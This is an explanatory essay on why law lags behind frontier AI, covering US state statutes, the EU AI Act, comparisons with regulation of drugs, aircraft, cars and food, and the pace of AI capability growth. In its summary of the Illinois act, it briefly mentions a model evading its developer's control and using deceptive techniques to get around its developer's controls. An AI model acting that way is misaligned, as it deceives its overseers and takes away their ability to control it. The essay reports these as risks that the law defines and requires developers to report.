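# Why AI law lags behind AI, and the case for regulating frontier models

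## What binding regulation is and what now applies to frontier AI

Frontier AI regulation is the law that governs companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of it is very new. California's statute, the first of its kind in a US state, took effect in January 2026, as Chip Dispatch reported in *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

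A public authority must approve a new airliner, drug or nuclear reactor before anyone may use it. Companies have always been able to sell most software without a safety regulator reviewing it first, and they seldom pay much when it fails. AI models came to market as software, and people disagree about whether that left a gap in the law. This raises three questions. Is software under-regulated, given that the code inside an aircraft or a pacemaker already has to meet strict rules? Does frontier AI need its own law, or would the general law on negligence, fraud and product safety be enough? If it does need its own law, which legal instrument would work?

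### How developers make, release and change a model

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and was not built for one stated use. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has much the same test, requiring that the model be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies). A model that drafts contracts, writes code and explains chemistry meets this test, but a program that only reads X-rays does not.

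Training starts with a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values are more or less random. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over a vast amount of text. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Engineers don't write the model's abilities in line by line. This matters a good deal for law because even the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it can do, and the tests can miss things.

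Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets them watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the model. Or they can publish the weights, creating an "open-weight" model that anyone can download and run, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

A model can also do a lot of work before any release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for research or evaluation. So a company could use a new model on its own code for months without deploying it. The act addresses internal use separately, through regular confidential summaries of its risks.

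Models also change after release, whereas an approved medicine keeps the same molecule. Developers go on fine-tuning a model, connecting it to new tools and replacing it with slightly different versions under the same name. Customers can often fine-tune it too, and people who have a model's open weights can train away its safeguards. A law therefore has to define when a changed model counts as a new one. Illinois requires a new report for any "substantially modified" version, but leaves each large developer to explain in its safety plan how it decides which changes are substantial.

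### What makes a model "frontier"

A frontier model usually means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level keeps rising, but a statute needs a definite threshold so that companies can tell whether it covers them. Lawmakers have mostly set the threshold in training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, not the number performed per second.

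California and Illinois set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, as does New York's final text, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. One chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously at that speed, would need about four months. The Illinois definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. A developer that uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations on the original run and 0.2 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, although neither stage alone reaches the threshold.

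(One trap for anyone comparing these laws: Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still list a $100 million compute-cost test for New York. That test comes from an earlier version of the bill, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework*, and legislators dropped it.)

The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. The state laws also consider a developer's size, and apply the fuller set of duties only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All of these laws use compute as a stand-in for capability because a company can count it and can know roughly what the total will be before a training run begins.

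The American laws also cover a narrow range of harms. They concern catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. These laws don't cover a chatbot that gives a million people bad tax advice, however much money they lose. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

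### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

Binding regulation is a rule that a public authority sets and backs with legal penalties or orders. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company that no authority can enforce as such. In May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include publishing a plan for managing severe risks. An outside tracker that CSIS cites later graded how well companies had kept these commitments. Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers got a C or worse, but no regulator could act on the low grades.

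The federal scheme that the White House set up in June 2026 is voluntary too. Participating companies give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has separate pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

A binding rule can be less demanding than a voluntary one. The voluntary CAISI agreements let government experts examine a model before its public release, which California's binding statute does not require. But unlike the agreements, the statute still binds a company when complying becomes expensive.

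Much of the present law combines binding requirements with voluntary commitments. California requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, its written plan for finding and reducing severe risks. The company decides most of what goes into the plan. But Kodama and Chen point out that once the plan is public, its commitments bind the company, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the EU, companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the underlying duties in the AI Act apply either way. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets those duties.

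### Rules before harm and rules after it

Some rules apply before anyone gets hurt. A health inspector can close a dirty kitchen even if no customer has fallen ill. Other rules apply afterwards, as when a diner with food poisoning sues the restaurant. Lawyers call the first kind *ex ante* and the second *ex post*.

An after-harm rule applies only once harm has occurred. A rule that can be broken without harm is a different kind, even if the penalty comes later. For example, California can seek a fine from a developer that fails to publish its safety framework, even if the developer's model has injured nobody, because the breach is the failure to publish. An after-harm rule can still influence a company long before any accident, since the expectation of a lawsuit can make it careful.

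Incident reporting can cover both actual harm and warning signs. The Illinois act gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the incidents on the list involve a death, an injury or some other actual harm. The exception is a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reporting this is closer to an airline reporting a near miss.

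Each approach has a weakness. A before-harm rule puts costs on every developer it covers, including those whose models would never have hurt anyone, and the people writing it have to guess in advance where the danger lies. An after-harm rule can be based on what actually happened, but it works only if a victim can prove the cause and the defendant can pay, and the damage from a catastrophe may exceed what the company owns. This is a large part of why people who worry most about extreme risks tend to want before-harm rules, while those who think the risks are speculative prefer to wait for the courts.

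### Product, maker and use

Rules also differ in what they apply to. For cars, crash standards apply to the product, duties to report defects and run recalls apply to the maker, and speed limits apply to how the car is used.

Much of the EU AI Act regulates how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It also lists "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Such rules fit a single-purpose tool better than a general-purpose model, which may sort CVs for one customer and debug code for another without its developer knowing much about either. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which places duties on the model's provider regardless of how customers later use the model.

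The American state laws regulate the developer more than the model. Because of the revenue test, two companies could train identical models and have quite different duties. That seems odd if the danger lies in the model, but more sensible if safety depends on staff, procedures and security, which a large company can better afford.

### Four instruments

Most proposals for frontier AI use some mix of four instruments.

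Disclosure rules require a company to give information to the public or a regulator. Nutrition labelling rules, for example, allow the sale of a very salty soup but require the label to show the salt content. California's law is mainly of this type. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims.

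Mandatory testing requires someone to examine the product itself. Many countries require this for cars through periodic roadworthiness inspections. The counterpart for AI is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An audit is different, though the two are often confused. Under the Illinois act, an outside auditor checks each year whether the company complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The auditor could find that a company followed its plan fully and still not know whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

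Licensing makes an activity unlawful without an authority's permission. A restaurant can't serve wine until the licensing board agrees, and the board can later revoke the licence. Registration can look similar: from January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But a developer meets those conditions by filing and paying, whereas a licence requires an official to judge that the applicant or the product is fit.

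Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. If a faulty toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner can sue the manufacturer. No official has to foresee the fault or inspect the toaster.

The four combine freely. A prescription drug goes through trials and needs approval, carries a label, and can still land its maker in court.

### The law in force in December 2026

The table summarizes the legal position of frontier developers. It leaves out general law, such as fraud or negligence law, which applies to AI companies as it does to everyone else.

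| Jurisdiction | Main rule for frontier developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| California | SB 53: published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act: similar to California, with registration and faster incident reports | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
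| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: similar to California, with a yearly outside audit | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| China | Security assessment and filing for public generative AI services able to influence public opinion | In force |
| United States (federal) | No frontier AI statute | Voluntary testing before release |
| United Kingdom | No AI act | General law only |

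Three American frontier AI laws have been enacted (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but only California's binds anyone yet. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state has since opened registration, and on November 17 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

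The federal government has no statute written for frontier models, but it can apply older powers to them. According to CSIS, it used export controls on June 12, 2026 to block non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The order was binding, and it came from an administration that otherwise opposes regulating AI developers.

Several stronger measures have been proposed but are not in force. In November 2026 the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presented recommendations for state-set safety standards, compulsory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. California did enact two related bills in the autumn. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety,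 and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia already had verification laws, as WilmerHale notes in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Senate negotiators have a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would also override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. This could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws in the table, two of them perhaps before their main duties apply.

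## Is software less regulated than physical products?

Most software faces fewer safety rules than physical products, but people who say so often exaggerate what the law requires of other products. For a fair comparison, the table covers the same five points for each industry in the United States: whether an authority must approve the product before sale, who tests it, who must report accidents, whether an authority can force a recall, and what disaster, if any, led to the rules.

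| Product | Approval before sale | Who tests it | Who must report accidents | Forced recall | What brought the rules in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes, for each new drug | The company; the regulator reviews its trials | The maker, within 15 days for serious unexpected side effects | Rarely; the regulator can seize stock or withdraw approval | Elixir Sulfanilamide (1937), thalidomide (1961–62) |
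| Aircraft | Yes; a "type certificate" for each design | The manufacturer, under official oversight | The operator, immediately | Yes; the regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet | Frequent crashes in the 1920s; the 1956 Grand Canyon collision |
| Cars | No, for crash safety | The maker; the regulator spot-checks cars after sale | The maker, within five working days of finding a safety defect | Yes | About 50,000 road deaths a year in the mid-1960s |
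| Nuclear reactors | Yes; a licence to build and to run each plant | The operator and designer; the regulator reviews and inspects | The operator, within hours | Yes; the regulator can shut a plant | None; licensing came before the industry |
| Restaurant food | A permit for the premises, not the recipes | Local inspectors check the kitchen | The operator, for a suspected outbreak, in most states | The health department can close the kitchen | Local outbreaks; Jack in the Box burgers (1993) |
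| Consumer software | No | The developer | Nobody in general; state laws require notice of data breaches | No agency has a clear power | None so far |

### Approval is rarer than it looks

The drug rules came in two steps. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a sweet-tasting chemical related to antifreeze and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people. No law required a safety test, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. A 1938 act made companies submit evidence that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA didn't object. Since a second act in 1962, companies have also had to show that the drug works and wait for the FDA to approve it.

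The United States does not vet cars for crash safety before they reach the public, so *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) is partly mistaken when it cites US vetting of cars as one reason for compulsory vetting of AI models. Under a 1966 act, the maker certifies its own cars against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some of them afterwards and crashes them to check. A new model does need an official certificate for its emissions, and EU countries approve the whole car in advance. The agency's main strength is its power over defects. The 1966 act required companies to tell owners about defects, and in 1974 Congress made the repairs free. The agency has estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 614,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, although makers would have adopted some of it without any law.

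Even where approval is compulsory, the company does most of the testing. Aviation officials let some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on the government's behalf. This failed badly with the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

Nuclear reactors are an exception to the usual pattern, in which regulation follows deaths. Congress required licences for civilian reactors in 1954, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened. This is an encouraging precedent for regulating AI before a disaster. But everybody had already seen what an atomic bomb could do, and the government had developed the technology itself and owned all the fuel.

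Software differs most consistently from other products in the rules for reporting defects and recalling products. A toaster, like ordinary software, needs no federal approval before sale. But a company that learns its toaster has a defect that could seriously injure someone must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can order a recall. The maker of an ordinary American computer program has no equivalent duty.

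### Sandwiches, tacos and milk

The comparison between AI and sandwich shops goes back at least to October 2023, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, expanded on it in July 2026 in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. Tegmark imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York, where a health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell sandwiches. He then proposes to release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots that nobody knows how to control. The inspector has to reply that all of this is legal.

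Others have made the comparison with different products. In June 2025, the Times Union commentary *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed out that a New York taco seller needs a licence, a food safety course and a health inspection. In October 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used milk and washing machines, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026).

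The core of the comparison is accurate. A New York sandwich shop needs a permit, and an inspector can close it. No American official has to inspect an AI model or its developer before the public can use it.

The claim that everything on Tegmark's list is legal is less accurate. Federal privacy law requires online services for children to get a parent's consent before collecting an 11-year-old's data. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to take steps against showing sexual images to users they know are minors. Deliberately helping a terrorist group get a biological weapon is a serious federal crime. But the law doesn't require developers to prove, before releasing a model, that it can't give a stranger such help.

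Frontier AI laws are now in force in California and the EU, and China requires security assessments. Tegmark's strongest version of the claim, that AI is "the only industry that is completely unregulated right now", is therefore his most outdated. He made it in a CNBC interview that MIT News excerpted. AI was also never the only such industry, since most other software had no safety standards either.

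Smith is right about milk, since inspectors regularly visit dairies. Washing machines are a weaker example, at least in America, where makers follow a voluntary industry standard. Regulators there act mainly after something goes wrong, as in 2016, when Samsung recalled about 2.8 million washers because some had shaken apart.

People who compare AI regulation with food safety seldom mention that a health inspector licenses the kitchen without testing individual sandwiches. The closest AI equivalent would be an inspection of a developer's security and procedures, which is much less than the product approval Tegmark wants. Health inspectors also have settled numerical limits to apply, such as a maximum of 5°C for cold food, while nobody has an equivalent limit for AI models.

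### Software that regulators do approve

Some software is regulated as strictly as any machine. The code that helps fly an airliner has to satisfy the aviation regulator, and developers usually do this by following DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard. The standard sorts software into five levels by the consequences of failure, from Level E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety and developers have no objectives to meet, to Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft and they have 71.

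Developers must be able to trace Level A code back to written requirements and show that tests cover each requirement. They must also show that each condition in the code's logic makes a difference by itself, which is particularly demanding. For example, if a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are spinning and the aircraft's weight is on them, testers need at least three cases. They have to show that reverse thrust comes on when both conditions are true, and stays off when only the wheels are spinning or only the weight is on them.

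Engineers can't do the same for a large language model, because its billions of weights don't correspond to written requirements. Even for conventional code, the method can only show that a program does what its designers specified. The 737 MAX's software behaved much as Boeing had designed it to, but the design mistakenly let it push the nose down based on one faulty sensor.

The FDA regulates medical software when it runs a device, such as a pacemaker, and sometimes when the software is itself the device, such as a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. The standard example of the danger is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Its makers had removed the hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models and relied on software instead. The FDA has since had to regulate products that keep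 changing, as AI models do. Since 2022, companies have been able to get a plan for future changes approved along with a device, so they can retrain an AI diagnostic tool within the agreed limits without applying again each time.

Nevada officials must approve a slot machine game before a casino can offer it, and the program must be set up to pay back at least 75% of the money that players bet over the long run. Its random choices must also pass a statistical test. Inspectors can later check that the code in a machine on the casino floor matches the approved copy. These checks didn't stop Ronald Harris, a programmer for the state, from using his access to rig machines in the 1990s.

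In all three cases the software has a fixed function, so a tester can say what a correct result would be. It also runs in a known setting. A slot machine sits in a licensed casino, and flight software runs on a particular aircraft flown by trained pilots. Finally, a regulator already existed. Legislatures didn't have to create an agency for flight software, because it was part of an aircraft that already needed a certificate.

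General-purpose AI models have no fixed function or known setting, and in the United States they came to market without a dedicated regulator. In *Why is AI so unregulated*, Katja Grace (writing as worldspiritsockpuppet) suggests this is because AI runs on computers, and regulating the movement of numbers on a computer feels unnatural to most people. This may be partly right, but it doesn't easily explain gambling regulation. Nevada regulates online poker as well as slot machines, and online poker is little more than numbers moving on computers. Officials there already saw gambling as their responsibility, and I suspect that mattered more than whether the game ran on a computer.

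### Why governments left the rest alone

The United States made a fairly deliberate choice to regulate ordinary software lightly. In July 1997, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out five principles for the internet. The private sector should lead. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. Where they had to step in, the law should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. Governments should also recognize that the internet was unlike earlier media, and promote online trade across borders.

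The framework was a policy statement without the force of law. It covered matters such as taxes, contracts, privacy and content, and didn't exempt any program from a safety rule. But it made self-regulation the default, so anyone who wanted a new rule for the internet had to explain why industry couldn't handle the problem itself. By 2000 the Federal Trade Commission had concluded that self-regulation was falling short on privacy and asked Congress for a law, but Congress didn't pass one. Software companies also used licence terms to escape most liability for defects.

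Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that choices like these have created a "regulatory debt" that is now due. This debt builds up when a government handles new technology with laws written for other purposes and other industries. AI companies train their models on web data, rent cloud computing, and reach customers through search engines and app stores. Congress never wrote suitable rules for those markets, so on this view a law covering only a few frontier developers would leave most of the problem in place. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency. Their account of how the gap arose is persuasive, but calling it a debt assumes that the missing laws would have been good, which opponents of regulation deny.

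With medical software, Congress had a regulator and chose to narrow its reach. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of program out of the legal definition of a medical device:

- administrative software for clinics and hospitals
- apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle
- electronic patient records
- software that stores or displays test results
- some tools that advise doctors on treatment

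A step counter is therefore exempt, but an app that detects an irregular heartbeat isn't. Software that advises doctors is exempt only if the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, without relying mainly on the software. That is easy with a program that applies a published dosing formula. It is much harder with a language model, because its explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

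Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. General-purpose chatbots mostly stay outside FDA review because companies don't market them for diagnosis or treatment, although plenty of people use them that way.

### The case for leaving software alone

Opponents of new rules can argue that governments were right to hold back from regulating software. When a spreadsheet crashes, the user restarts it, and the developer can send every customer a fix overnight, which a car maker can't do for a cracked brake pipe. If most software failures are small and easy to reverse, requiring approval before sale would cost far more than it saved.

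Most software failures are minor, but some do serious harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from a faulty accounting program called Horizon. Some went to prison. For much of that time, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Horizon was ordinary business software, so no safety regulator had reason to examine it.

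Another argument is that software has always been subject to law. Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026) notes that privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection, employment and intellectual property laws all apply to AI. Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026) argues for using these laws first. In a 2023 comment that Willison reproduced, the AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued that reckless uses of AI may need regulation, "same as any software really", but that the technology itself doesn't.

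Some people who distrust the AI companies start from the same premise. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout says the companies are on track to build products so dangerous that existing law already prohibits them. Teachout sees their calls for a special AI regulator and for preemption of state law as attempts to escape the general law.

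These laws can carry large penalties. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook pay $5 billion over its handling of users' data. But the case was about privacy promises, and the penalty came years after the conduct. Existing law can punish a company for misleading people or mishandling their data, but it rarely requires the company to test a program for danger and tell anyone the result.

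Supporters of light rules also credit them with the growth of the American internet industry. The industry did grow while rules were light, but the United States also had venture capital, strong universities and a huge home market. Europe had no general safety law for software in those years either, and it didn't produce a company comparable to Google.

There is better evidence that a specific rule can shrink a software market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied about 4 million apps in Google's store around when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that new launches fell by half. This is a real loss, though some of those apps may have depended on harvesting data to survive, and the study doesn't estimate the value of the privacy that people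 gained.

Approval regimes have larger drawbacks, and drugs are the classic example. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that about 40 new drugs a year reached American patients before the 1962 act and about 16 a year after it. He found little sign that the act had kept ineffective drugs off the market. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries, so the act probably caused only part of it. Delay is still a problem. Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting for AI, concedes that the FDA can take years or even decades to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that it approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

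Delay can also save people. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Tegmark uses the case as an example of regulation fixing an industry after the harm was done. But in the United States an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept the drug off the market under the weaker 1938 act by repeatedly asking for more data. Some of the delay comes from a shortage of staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and typical review times fell by roughly half within the decade.

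It is hard to tell how much regulation has added to the cost of nuclear power. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. But construction had begun before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt during the project. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in American reactor costs. Still, when reactors weren't built, utilities burned coal instead, and the smoke killed people. Regulators are much more likely to be blamed for a nuclear accident than for those deaths.

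Food-cart regulation also has a downside. New York City capped its full-time food-cart permits at about 3,000 in the early 1980s, and some holders later rented theirs out illegally for as much as $20,000. The hygiene rules didn't require a cap, but once an activity needs a permit, the people who already have one have a reason to keep others out. AI executives who ask for regulation are now suspected of the same motive, as The Express Tribune's report on Smith mentions.

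### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has begun to regulate most software. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". The Act covers hardware and software whose expected use involves a connection to a device or network, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This includes baby monitors and smartwatches, as well as ordinary apps and computer programs. The Act excludes cars, aircraft and medical devices because they have their own rules.

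The reporting duties took effect first, on September 11, 2026. They apply when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and a final report on a severe incident within a month.

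A company must report a flaw only if there is "reliable evidence" that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission, according to Brombach (2026) in *CRA Reporting*, so one that finds a flaw before any attacker does has nothing to report. Brombach also calls the result a public report, but ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that the notices go to national security response teams and to ENISA itself, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The online platform for filing them was not yet available on September 3. It was running by September 14, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

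The rest of the act applies from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. Most will assess their own products, but some sensitive products, such as firewalls, may need an outside assessor. Authorities will be able to order recalls, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Apart from the outside assessments, this is close to the American system for cars, which backs self-certification with defect reports and recalls.

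Small developers are unhappy with the act. One, quoted in Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), complains that the five years start again whenever someone buys a particular version of an app. A German press release, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), calls for a slimmer act that would spare mid-sized firms. Companies are still waiting for much of the technical detail, and the first European standard to support the act came out only on November 18, 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). The act will not fully apply for another year, and there is no good evidence yet on whether it makes products safer or drives small developers out.

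For AI, the act closes only part of the gap. A company that sells a chatbot app in Europe will have to protect it against hackers and report successful attacks. But the act is about the product's security, so an app could meet every requirement while the model behind it gave a user working instructions for a weapon.

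## How far the law is behind and why

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. Lawyers call this the pacing problem. The usual explanation, given by the writer Larry Downes in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), is that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change a little at a time.

David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University, described a related difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, people have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910 a city could easily have planned its streets and shops so that nobody needed a car, but few people foresaw smog and traffic jams. By 1970 both were obvious, but millions of people had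 bought houses that they could reach only by car.

A faster legislature would help with the pacing problem, but it wouldn't do much about Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers might still not know what to put in the law.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's law, applies the same idea to AI and calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI develops so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious risks. California's law partly resolves this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use when writing later laws.

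### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The EU AI Act is the best example for measuring the lag because it has a clear starting date and the EU has already had to amend it.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, with no chapter on general-purpose models | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act | 39 |
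| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine the providers of these models | 63 |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their use was, which left no obvious place for a general-purpose model. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* by the European Parliament's research service.

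Drafting and negotiation took 39 of the 63 months before the Commission could fine anyone. The other 24 were a waiting period set by the Act, partly to give companies time to prepare. The lag is shorter if counted from ChatGPT's release, at 32 months until the duties began and 44 until the Commission could impose fines.

The high-risk rules have done worse, largely because of missing technical standards. The Act requires companies to make their systems accurate and robust, but it doesn't specify what test a CV-sorting program has to pass. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, published in October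 2026, covers only how a company manages quality. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested standards by then. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead, which doesn't give them the same legal presumption.

The EU therefore postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the two signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July. The Parliament's research service wrongly gives the adoption date as 29 May. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the stand-alone high-risk rules would have begun.

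The amendment took only eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act. An approaching deadline seems to have helped, though postponing a duty is also easier than writing one. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament and Council reached a deal the following May after failing to agree in April, according to *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the technology-law society SCL. The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its announcement.

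The amendment also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The EU added this ban less than two years after the Act came into force, citing the spread of such tools since then as one reason.

### How much AI changed in the meantime

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, a simple formula shows how much it grows while a law is in preparation:

doublings = months elapsed ÷ doubling time

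growth = 2 to the power of the number of doublings

The best-known doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It gives models tasks that people have also attempted, and measures each task's length by how long people took. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

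METR (2026) noted when it revised its data that, in its first data set, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, puts the latest figure at about four months. It attributes this figure to METR's original chart, which conflicts with METR's own account. The four-month figure probably describes the faster progress of recent models.

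The table applies these rates to the 63 months between the Commission's proposal and its power to fine.

| Assumed doubling time | Doublings in 63 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 9 | about 500-fold |
| 7 months to the end of 2023, then 4 months | about 12.3 | about 5,000-fold |
| 4 months throughout | 15.75 | about 55,000-fold |

The bottom row is almost certainly too high, because it applies the recent pace to years when progress was slower. The middle row is more realistic, although the date of the switch is an assumption. At the four-month rate, the sixteen-month postponement of the stand-alone high-risk rules allows time for four more doublings, or a 16-fold increase.

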